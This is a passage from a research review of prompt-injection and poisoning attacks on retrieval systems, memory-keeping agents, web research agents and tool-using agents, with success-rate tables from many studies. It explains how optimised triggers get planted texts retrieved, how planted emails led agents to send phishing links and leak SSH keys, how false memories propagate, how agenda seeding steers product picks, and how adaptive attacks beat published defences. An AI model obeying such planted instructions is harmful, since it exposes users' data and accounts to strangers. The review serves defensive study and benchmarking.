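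In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a system would retrieve a planted instruction in response to an ordinary question. They used 11 standard collections, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions from each, and planted one text per question. They counted the text as retrieved if it ranked in the top five results.

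An instruction with no preparation never worked in any of the collections. Putting a copy of the question in front of the instruction, as in PoisonedRAG, helped in several collections but reached only about 20% in a collection of debating arguments.

Chang and colleagues overcame this obstacle by splitting the planted text into two fragments. The attack fragment contains the instruction, and the trigger fragment, usually ten tokens long, serves only to make the whole text match the question more closely.

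The attacker only needs to send texts to the embedding model and read the numbers it returns, a service that several companies sell. He does not need to see the collection or the model's parameters. But he cannot try every trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences.

To search this space, the researchers adapted a standard technique, the cross-entropy method. It first draws thousands of random sequences, with every token equally likely in every position. It scores each sequence by placing it in front of the attack fragment and computing the combined text's similarity to the question. It keeps the best-scoring fifth, makes the tokens that are common in that group more likely in the same positions, and draws again. If "toner" fills the first position in 1% of all the sequences but in 4% of the best fifth, the next round will draw it there more often.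 After 30 rounds, the draws cluster around a few high-scoring sequences.

The method can treat each position separately because many embedding models roughly average over the tokens in a text, so the effect of a word usually doesn't depend heavily on its neighbours. When the researchers scattered the trigger's tokens at random through the planted text, retrieval stayed at 80% or more on five of eight embedding models. It fell to 6% on OpenAI's model, which is more sensitive to word order, but a new search with the tokens in other positions could recover much of the loss.

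A search takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. At the prices of OpenAI or Voyage AI, that costs $0.21 per target question.

The planted text ranked in the top five results for nearly 100% of questions in most of the collections. In the two hardest, the rate typically exceeded 80% with a longer trigger of about 15 tokens. The paper's summary reports near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but this combines two separate tests. One tested a single embedding model on all 11 collections. The other tested all eight models on one collection of financial questions, where the retrieval rate was 100% for seven models and 90% for OpenAI's.

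The size of a collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded. Success depended instead on s_K, the score that the planted text had to beat. In the largest collection, s_K averaged 0.82 for the questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. Search spammers similarly preferred queries with few honest competitors. A company could probably make its own collection somewhat harder to poison by keeping good documents on the questions its staff ask most, though the attack often succeeded against strong competition too.

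### One email in a mailbox

Chang and colleagues then tested the attack on agents that could search email, send messages and run code. The mailbox came from the public archive of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, and the researchers planted one malicious email for each. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

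The agents often reworded the user's question before searching, which made copying that question into the malicious emails less effective. With GPT-4o, this method got one of the emails retrieved in only 56% of attempts. Emails with an optimised trigger were still retrieved almost every time. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded when the email contained a trigger, the user's question and the instruction. Each figure is an average over five runs of the ten questions.

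| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Make it send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Make it copy the attack into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Make it send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Make it run code that leaks login keys, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Make it run code that leaks login keys, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

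Retrieval was nearly perfect in every row, but attack success ranged from 2% to 98%. GPT-4o usually declined to run suspicious code but readily sent messages, perhaps because sending email is routine work for an assistant. An operator who tests an agent on one kind of harm therefore learns little about the others.

In the last row, a coordinating agent divided the work among several others, and GPT-4o leaked the SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other computers) in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email or the user's question, and trusted the code because it came from another agent in the group. They did not test this explanation directly.

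When the researchers skipped retrieval and put the bare instruction directly into the same agent team's context, GPT-4o leaked the keys in only 58% of runs. The words that get a document retrieved may also make its instruction look relevant to the task, in which case the instruction's chances of being retrieved and being followed are not independent. But results varied a lot between repeats, so some of the difference could be chance.

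### What these attackers already had

In all of these experiments, the attacker can already write to the source the agent retrieves from. This is realistic for a mailbox, because anyone can send an email. To poison a company's internal documents, the attacker would need an insider or a stolen account, and text planted on Reddit or Wikipedia has to get past the moderators.

In these experiments, the attacker also knows what the user will ask. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG use the exact question, and Chang and colleagues built a separate trigger for each question, though they also found that one trigger could cover several phrasings. At $0.21 per question, preparing for 10,000 questions would cost $2,100. Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker, but he would still have to predict the subject of the user's question.

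The attacker also needs a good guess about which embedding model the system uses. Triggers built for OpenAI's model worked fairly well on other models, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the eight models. But a trigger built for a small Qwen model reached only 10% on OpenAI's.

These tests don't use a live search engine. The systems rank by similarity alone, whereas a web search engine also considers links, reputation and signs of spam. Some private systems combine embeddings with keyword search or use another model to re-rank the results, but Chang and colleagues tested neither. Keyword search stopped the gibberish passages of 2023, but it might be less effective against an email that also contains the user's question, because it ranks text by matching words.

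Most of the models that read the planted texts are old. PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how often a current model would follow them. The retrieval results may stay relevant longer because they depend on the embedding model, which an operator can keep when upgrading the language model. Replacing the embedding model requires computing a new embedding for every stored passage.

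### Memory as a database that the agent writes

An attacker does not need write access to an agent's long-term memory, because the agent's own software writes to it. After a task, the software saves a record or a summary of what happened. Before a later task, it fetches the memories that best match the new request and adds them to the context. Text from a web page that the agent reads during one task can therefore enter a private database and return to the context in a later task.

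*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. In terms of the earlier chain:

chance of harm in a later task = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

When an agent summarizes planted text before storing it, the attack can still work as long as the summary keeps the attacker's meaning. The summary can even help the attacker by changing who the text appears to come from. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates how a user wants invoices handled. An agent without memory might send one invoice to the attacker, but an agent with memory might save the false statement as the user's own preference and forward every later invoice too.

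A planted preference attacks goal integrity more directly than a false product claim does, because the agent has good reason to follow its principal's preferences and its memory no longer shows that a stranger wrote this one. Commercial assistants also have this weakness. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented memories about their users.

Persistence also makes low success rates more serious. Suppose a stored instruction has a 3% chance of taking effect in each later task. If the chances are independent, the probability that it takes effect at least once in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.

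### Corrupting the agent's plan

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises several earlier memory attacks for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory store or the agent itself. The plan-injection experiments in *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) rely on such access, because the researchers wrote false steps directly into the plan that a web agent keeps while it works. An outsider might manage this if an agent stores its context with a careless cloud provider or in an unprotected file, but the experiments do not show how a web page could do it.

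The experiments show what happens once the plan is corrupt. The main target was Agent-E, an open-source agent in which one component plans and another operates the browser. GPT-4o did the planning. The researchers wrote 15 cases for each of four aims and ran each case five times. False plan steps related to the user's task made the agent express the attacker's opinion in 94.7% of runs and advertise a product in 78.7%, but give a false factual answer in only 18.7%.

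A planted instruction to send the user's address to a website never worked when it was unrelated to the user's task, but worked in 35.6% of runs when it was related. A chain of plausible steps worked in 53.3%. Such a chain might go from finding a recipe to finding a nearby restaurant, then to looking up the user's address and sending it off.

The office manager's request for the "best" printer is more a matter of opinion than of fact, so an added step that favours one brand does not visibly conflict with anything. This gives some support to the idea that open-ended goals are easier to redirect, although 15 cases per aim is a small sample.

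Patlan and colleagues also added warnings about untrusted content to the agents' prompts. These made attacks through web pages much less successful, but when the context was corrupted, Agent-E still leaked private data in 46% of runs and Browser-use, which has no separate planner, in 63%. The warnings told the agents to distrust what they retrieved, but a corrupted plan looks like the agent's own work.

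### From one website to another

In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call eTAMP, in which the attacker can only add text to a web page, such as a seller writing a product description. An agent reads the page during an ordinary task and completes the task normally, but the planted instruction goes into its saved record of the task. The instruction applies only on a different website. When a later task takes the agent there, it may buy the attacker's product or post a five-star review that nobody requested.

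The delay defeats the sensible precaution of allowing an agent to act only on the website that its current task requires. The agent could not post on the second site during the first task, but it has permission to do so during the later task, when the instruction is already in its memory.

The researchers ran about 280 pairs of tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a classified-advertisement site, and measured the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. A planted text that posed as an urgent system message succeeded in 22.3% of tasks with GPT-5.2, and a plainer instruction succeeded in 19.5% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. With the other four models, neither text succeeded in more than 5.7% of tasks. Two of the more resistant models found the hidden instruction at least 98.9% of the time when asked to look for it, so their resistance was not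 just a failure to notice it.

Another version of the text told the agent to take the attacker's action if it ran into trouble. The researchers then made the websites unreliable by dropping clicks, reversing scrolling and garbling typed text. The attack's success rate rose from 3.6% to 32.5% with GPT-5-mini and from 6.4% to 23.4% with GPT-5.2. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that agents in difficulty are easier to manipulate. But the instruction applied only to agents in difficulty, so the faults also met its condition. The agents also took about twice as many steps on the faulty sites, which gave the attack more opportunities. Separating these effects would require testing an unconditional instruction on the same faulty sites.

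The main results also don't test whether an agent would come across the planted text or whether a memory system would later retrieve it. The researchers placed the text in the saved record themselves, then put that record directly into the context of the later task without running a memory search. In a separate test where agents browsed freely, GPT-OSS-120B came across the plainer instruction in 75.2% of first tasks and obeyed it in 17.9% of the later tasks that followed those encounters, or 13.5% overall (0.752 × 0.179). The researchers chose pairs of tasks on similar subjects, which makes retrieval plausible, but the chance that a real memory system would fetch the record remains unknown.

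Even without an attack, the best of these agents completed only 17% of the tasks. A more capable agent might notice more of the attacks, or it might carry out the attacker's action more reliably.

### Memories that copy themselves

eTAMP covers only memory that stores complete records, whereas many agents condense what they save. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems that process their contents in different ways, for example by extracting facts or by linking notes in a graph. They added the attacker's text once, to the result of a single tool call, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The benchmark contains 155 sequences of between 3 and 60 sessions. Some begin with dozens of harmless conversations, which compete with the planted text for retrieval.

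The main target was a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. All five memory systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a specific system raised the attacker's success by roughly 2% to 31%. Condensing memories therefore does not reliably remove an attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and fetching more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings, so developers have a reason not to cut back.

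Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, in which later sessions create new entries with the same content. If an agent retrieves the false invoice preference, forwards an invoice and saves a record of doing so, its memory then contains a second version of the preference in the agent's own words. A user who deletes the original entry may leave that version in place.

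## Experiments with agents that research the open web

The attackers in the database experiments usually knew which question the system would search for. They lose much of that advantage against research agents, which write their own searches and change them as they read. These agents, which companies sell under names like Deep Research, may read hundreds of web pages for one question and return a long report with citations. Reading so many pages gives an agent more chances to notice a falsehood, but also more chances to come across an attacker's page.

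### From one question to many searches

A research agent works in rounds. Its planner, which is usually a language model with its own prompt, splits the user's question into smaller questions and turns them into searches. The agent reads some of the results and takes notes, and the planner uses the notes to choose the next searches. With G for the user's question and N_t for the notes after round t:

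searches in round t + 1 = Plan(G, N_t)

N_(t+1) = N_t + notes on the pages those searches return

The user writes G once. Strangers write nearly everything that goes into N_t, and from the second round onwards the searches depend on both.

Suppose the office manager asks for a report on the best office printer under $300. The agent first searches for reviews and prices. One buying guide mentions humidity tolerance, so the agent next searches for humidity tests and finds the dishonest seller's test report, which might never have ranked in a search for "best office printer". The agent followed up an unfamiliar term, as a good researcher would, and none of the pages contained instructions for it. A developer could prevent this by fixing the list of searches before the agent reads anything, but the agent then couldn't follow up legitimate leads either.

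An attacker can deliberately build a trail of this kind. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied data injection, planted three kinds of document. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, bait documents match the agent's first search, linking documents lead it to rewrite its query, and the rewritten query retrieves the attacker's evidence. That evidence only has to match the rewritten query, so it can have little in common with the user's question.

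Most research sessions are fairly short. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses six months of logs from a search service built for research agents. The logs contain 14.44 million searches in 3.97 million sessions, or about 3.6 per session. More than 90% of the multi-step sessions had ten steps or fewer. Commercial products may run many more searches.

Even a few extra searches can make an agent more likely to retrieve an attacker's page. If each search independently has a 10% chance of returning the page, the agent has a 61% chance of seeing it at least once in nine searches. But the extra searches also return legitimate pages that may contradict it, which may make the agent less likely to adopt what the attacker's page says.

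### Pages that agents keep returning to

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) presents an attack called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). The attacker posts an ordinary comment that adds a few words to a page agents already fetch often, such as a Reddit thread, and so does not need to get a new page ranked.

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. The topics included cancelling a Comcast contract, antivirus software and places for brunch. Pages from sites with user-generated content made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. Each agent had at least 10 topics on which it retrieved the same editable page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for all 11 questions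 in a group of product comparisons.

For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the editable page that the agent had retrieved most often. They intercepted the agent's search results and added text promoting an invented business or product, so nothing false appeared on the real web. If the agent's searches did not return the page, the attack had no effect. In the main test, they added about 13 words to the page's search-result excerpt, which is normally about 25 words long.

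The study measured whether the agent received the altered page (exposure), cited it in its report (citation) and named the invented product in its report (mention). The table gives the results with one altered page per topic.

| Agent | Exposed | Cited the page | Named the product | Named the product, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
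| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's summary states that reports cited the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of cases, and Luo and colleagues repeat this claim. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that mentioned the invented product, counting only runs in which the agent received the altered page (the last column). Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the product, and 34% to 61% cited the page.

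STORM fetched the most pages per question, about 28, and had the highest exposure. OmniThink fetched about six and had the lowest. This fits the idea that more searching raises the chance of retrieving an altered page, though three agents are too few to establish a pattern. The agents also handle fetched pages differently. Co-STORM stores every excerpt, while OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and mentions to between 33% and 46%.

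Results also varied by subject. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. No agent was exposed when researching weight-loss supplements, because hardly any editable page came up for more than one question.

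After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting text to influence AI answers. In response, the researchers tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from forum posts about substances with little evidence behind them, using planted text that promoted a compound that does not exist. The agent received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named the compound in 10%. The altered pages came up less often than in the main test because the questions were more varied. When Co-STORM did receive the text, it named the compound in 46.5% of runs, close to the 50.6% in the main test.

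The main test favours the attacker in two respects. The researchers chose pages from the agents' own search logs, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary Google searches. They also wrote directly into the excerpt, which the search engine normally composes, so a comment far down a thread might not appear there. A separate test with whole Reddit threads removes the second advantage. About 130 words at the end of a thread, at most 4% of all the text the agent retrieved, still got the invented name into 30% to 53% of the reports from exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such comments would survive moderation.

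A mention is also only a modest success for the attacker. One sample report lists the invented restaurant alongside several real ones, and the user might well choose one of those.

### Changing the standard of comparison

Luo and colleagues set a harder target, to make the attacker's product the agent's top recommendation. They compared agenda seeding, the attack that uses an invented measure such as humidity tolerance, with promotional pages and planted instructions.

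The experiment covered 20 product categories, including robot vacuums and portable power stations, with five invented models in each. Scores on four ordinary criteria set the true ranking of the models, and the attacker's product came third. A language model then used the scores to write 18 honest web pages for each category. A sparse version, representing products that few people write about, had only six honest pages per category.

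The test agent searched this small artificial web by keyword and read the top four results for each query. It ran three searches, then two or three more in each of two further rounds, and finished by giving a ranking and a top pick. Without an attack, it picked the best product every time.

Every attack used three new pages on three different sites, and the attacker never knew what the agent would search for. The promotional pages used GEO techniques, such as statistics and expert quotations, to present the product as the best overall. For the second attack, the researchers added to each of these pages one sentence telling AI assistants to put the product first. The agenda-seeding pages contained no instructions. The buying guide introduced the invented measure, and a laboratory report and a technical explainer claimed that the attacker's product did best on it.

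The table shows how often the agent made the attacker's product its top pick. Each figure covers 100 runs with three different models.

| Attack | 18 honest pages | 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional pages (GEO) | 0% | 6% |
| Promotional pages with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

The agent read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly every report, but the honest reviews contradicted them, and the agent sided with the majority. No honest page discussed the invented measure, so nothing contradicted it, and at least 96% of the reports in the agenda seeding runs mentioned it.

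The attack changes the agent's working goal, even though the user's question stays in its context word for word. A research agent turns "best" into a list of questions, which determines what it searches for and how it ranks the products. Agenda seeding adds a question to this list and presents it as more important than the others, whereas a planted claim gives a false answer to a question already on the list. The agent spent part of its research on the attacker's question, searching for the invented measure by name, in 72% of runs with many honest pages and 88% of runs with few.

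The models differed widely in how often they ranked products by the invented measure rather than only mentioning it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussed the measure in every report but chose the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs with many honest pages and 7.5% of runs with few. Qwen3.8-Flash chose it in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively, and Kimi-K3 chose it in 30% of runs in both versions. All three resisted the promotional pages about equally well, so a model's resistance to advertising may be a poor predictor of its ability to question a standard.

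The research loop strengthened the attack but was not essential to it. In tests of two of the models with many honest pages, limiting the agent to one round of searching lowered the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2%. With few honest pages, 82% of runs found the pages about the measure in the first round. Discarding follow-up searches that strayed too far from the user's question reduced the share of runs that searched for the measure from 76% to 54%, but the agent picked the attacker's product as often as before (20%). Whether the measure gets into the agent's notes seems to matter more than how it gets there.

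The web in these experiments was very small. The attacker wrote 3 of the 21 pages about each product category in the fuller version, and 3 of 9 in the sparse one. The honest pages all came from the same table of scores, so they agreed more than real reviews do, which probably made the promotional pages look less effective than they would be in practice. The three attacks also did not receive equal effort. The planted instruction was a single plain sentence, and an attacker who revised it against the target model might do better. The study included 3,520 runs, but these were spread over many combinations of attack, model and defence. Luo and colleagues present the result as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of its success against real products.

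### Whether cross-checking corrects the agent

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents benefit from looking for a second source when they meet a surprising claim. They wrote 300 cases, each pairing an ordinary question with one unreliable website, with 60 cases for each of five risks: planted instructions, misinformation, hidden advertising, bias and harmful advice. They added the website in last place to real Google results, but only for the agent's first search. Any later searches returned only genuine results, so the agent could correct itself.

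The experiments covered 17 models in up to three agent designs. The table shows the attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini as a share of all test runs.

| Design | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact words | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches, if the model asks for them | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research, with repeated rounds of searching and review | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

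The deep research design stopped most of the planted instructions but far fewer of the false claims. The experiments did not isolate the reason for this gap, but the gap means that a low success rate for instructions is weak evidence that false claims also fail.

Much of the improvement came from searching more rather than from the more elaborate design. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to make exactly nine searches, the attack succeeded in 36.7% of runs with the simpler tool-calling design and 46.2% with deep research. When the model could stop at any point, the attack succeeded in about 74% of runs with the tool-calling design, whether the limit was three, six or nine searches, because the model usually stopped early. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by making an agent search more, though each extra search adds delay and expense.

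Newer and larger models did much better. With tool calling, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 never followed a planted instruction, though other kinds of unreliable content still misled it. All the rates apply to deliberately difficult cases, because Dong and colleagues kept only those in which the planted website had already misled a small model.

In *SafeSearch*, later searches dilute the effect of the single planted page. If the agent makes nine searches and each returns five genuine results, that page is 1 of 46 results, or about 2%. An attacker who can add one page to the results of every search supplies 9 of 54, or about 17%, and can make those pages support one another. Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack, uses this approach to build a consistent story across the whole investigation. Luo and colleagues report that multi-round agents often resisted a single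 page, but that the attack's success rose significantly when the attacker had a page in every set of results, which requires much more access than a website owner has.

An attacker can also fake agreement without any such access. For *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed pages about invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, presents the same false claim at three levels of sophistication, with 770 planted pages at each level. The lowest level simply states the claim in a personal or community post. The middle level places it in a natural-looking guide or ranking, and the highest adds ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seem to confirm it.

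Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions at each level. Bi and colleagues counted an agent as fooled if it had seen the invented brand and its final answer presented the brand favourably, even just as "worth considering". The average rate rose from 43% at the lowest level to 48% and then 51%. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 2, how well the agents recognised that the evidence was unreliable. The average score fell from 1.02 to 0.33, a decline they call the corroboration trap.

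A prompt that urged caution helped, and its effect on checking shows that the agents' mistake was failing to verify the brand. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched specifically for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new, genuine page. Without the prompt, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they saw the brand. The table shows the results with the prompt.

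| Presentation of the false claim | Runs with an independent check | Runs that endorsed the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| Claim in a natural context | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| Claim with apparent confirmation | 17.2% | 38.6% |

The agents checked equally often at every level but endorsed the brand more often when the claim came with apparent confirmation, so the better-supported lies did not succeed by discouraging checks. The larger problem may be that even with the prompt, more than four in five runs included no independent check.

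It is unclear how often checking corrects an agent that has already accepted the claim. With the cautious prompt, agents that had accepted the brand and then checked it changed their minds in 9 of 11 cases at the lowest level, 6 of 9 at the middle level and 2 of 3 at the highest. The lower rates at the two higher levels suggest that fabricated support makes recovery harder, but three cases at the highest level are too few to show much. The study also does not isolate the effect of agreement between sources, because the pages at the highest level look more official as well as better supported. Individual models also departed from the overall pattern. With the cautious prompt, Kimi-K3 endorsed the invented brand in 10.9% of runs at the lowest level, 24.2% at the middle level and 18.8% at the highest.

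Bi and colleagues compared agents that could search only once with agents that could search in several rounds, using Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents that could keep searching endorsed fewer invented brands under both prompts, but they were not reliably better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. An agent may drop a fake brand only because it has found better-known alternatives, in which case it would remain vulnerable when alternatives are scarce.

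Letting the models reason before answering also helped. Under the ordinary prompt, reasoning reduced how often Kimi-K3 was fooled from 47.8% to 38.1%, and how often Qwen3.8-27B was fooled from 50.3% to 34.2%. The agenda seeding experiments ran with reasoning switched off, so the attacks might have succeeded less often with it on.

When Luo and colleagues told their agent to cross-check its sources and distrust measures that only a few sites used, agenda seeding succeeded in 8.8% of runs instead of 20%. But with no attack, the share of runs in which the agent named the best product fell from 100% to 86%, mostly because it declined to choose any product. Under attack, it found the best product slightly less often with the warning than without it (66% against 73%), so the warning did not make it better at telling which evidence was sound.

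### Sandboxes and commercial products

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial deep research product. Outsiders cannot intercept the searches such a product runs on its company's servers, so to attack one they would have to publish false text on the real web, where other people and AI systems would find it. Zhang and colleagues considered this unethical and tested only the open-source agents.

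A sandbox is well suited to comparisons because researchers can give every agent the same pages and change only the attack, the model or the number of searches. They can then be fairly confident about what caused a difference. One such comparison found that false claims remain more effective than planted instructions when agents do extra searches. These comparisons are more likely than the percentages to hold for a commercial product, especially if it uses one of the tested models. But a company adds its own instructions, filters and search methods, and the results for GPT-4.1-mini show how much the surrounding software can matter.

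Sandboxes are much weaker evidence about retrieval. WARP comes closest to real conditions, because its agents used live Google results and had to find the altered page themselves. In *SafeSearch*, the researchers supplied the page to the agent. In the agenda seeding study, the attacker competed with at most 18 honest pages on the same subject. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows how much this competition matters. About 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer in controlled tests, but just under 25% did when the collection held more than 100,000 clean documents. A commercial search engine also takes time to index new text, and site moderators may delete the text before then.

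Zhang and colleagues examined what commercial products cite by putting their 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, without any attack. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's citations, and 102 editable pages each appeared in its answers to two or more questions on the same topic. Gemini cited one video, about cancelling a Comcast service, 19 times. Only 3 of the OpenAI product's 748 citations were to user-generated content.

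This suggests that an attacker who edits popular forum threads would be more likely to succeed against Gemini than against OpenAI's product. OpenAI's product could still be vulnerable, because citations show only the pages that a product credits. An agent can read a forum thread, search for an idea it found there, and cite only the results of that search.

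## Benchmarks and attack competitions for agents that take actions

A research agent gives its report to a person, who decides what to do with it. Other agents send emails, run code, change account settings and spend money themselves. A successful attack on one of these usually leaves evidence that a program can check for, such as a sent message or a deleted file. This makes large standardised tests practical, and researchers have built many since 2024. Nearly all of them use planted instructions.

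### How a test is built

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the office manager's agent is safe to use with email. She writes a user task, which is to find last month's printer invoice and report the total. She picks an injection point where a stranger could write, here the body of one email in a simulated mailbox. She then chooses an attacker goal, forwarding the invoice to an outside address, and plants text in the email asking for it. After the agent runs, a program checks the sent folder, and the attack succeeded if the invoice went to the outside address. A separate check tests whether the agent reported the right total.

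*Heads of Security* (2026) sets out the usual measures. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of runs in which it completes the attacker's task. Utility under attack is utility measured while the attacker's planted text is present. An agent can score high on both utility under attack and attack success, because it can forward an invoice as the attacker instructed and still report the right total to the user.

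Utility matters because an agent that does nothing never carries out an attacker's task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares eleven models on two tests of this kind. On one, Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's task in 4.6% of runs but completed 22% of the users' tasks even when nobody attacked it.

### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP

InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) plants instructions in the result of a single simulated tool call. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticised it for offering no way to check whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets agents take several steps with simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools. It contains 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker's task, according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). Its standard attack is a fixed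 template that poses as an important message from the user.

Evtimov and colleagues built WASP from working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and a forum like Reddit. The attacker could write only posts, comments and issue reports, as any member can. The researchers made 84 test cases by combining 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the account's email address, with two simple user tasks and two forms of attack text. A language model judged whether the agent had started to follow the attacker's text, and a program checked whether it had finished the attacker's task.

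| Model | Started the attacker's task | Finished it | Finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Most of the attacker's tasks took several steps, and the agents often lost track of them. The researchers traced one GPT-4o agent action by action. Its first action after reading the attack served the attacker in nearly half of the cases, but it then often returned to the user's task or clicked on something irrelevant. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and warn that attacks could become more effective as agents improve. The result for o1 fits that warning, although the five models ran in different agent software.

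An agent can also complete some of WASP's tasks without reading the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post a fixed comment on an issue without reading the issue, which contains the attack. A harder version of the task requires the agent to choose between two comments based on what the issue says.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2025 the prewritten attacks in all three benchmarks hardly ever worked on frontier models. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, found WASP's attacks too weak to test a defence and replaced them with scripts that performed the attacker's actions directly.

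AgentDojo's fixed attack still works against some current models. Reflection AI ran the attack in its own agent software in 2026. It succeeded in 43.4% of runs with Inkling 1T and 32.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, but in only 0.1% with GLM-5.3 and 0.0% with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Why fixed attacks give misleading scores

A fixed attack shows only whether one particular text works against a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, with attacks that could be revised. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

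The agent tests used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and an automated search for attack texts. A language model reads the attacker's goal and some earlier attempts, then writes new versions. The software plants each version in a tool's result and runs the agent. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close the attempt came to the goal, and the search keeps a varied set of the best texts to improve in the next round. It stops when an attempt succeeds or after 800 queries to the agent.

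The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, for two of the four models tested. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
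|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| User's request repeated after the retrieved text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a defence only against this attack would conclude that it worked perfectly, even if it did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini equally often with and without PromptGuard.

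The paper's summary reports success rates above 90% against most defences, but with GPT-5 Mini the rate did not exceed 81% against any defence. The search was also fairly quick, typically needing 13 to 110 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded, depending on the model and defence.

These attackers could watch the agent's responses, and against classifiers they also saw the classifier's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker to realistic resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because the design itself would make the attack fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

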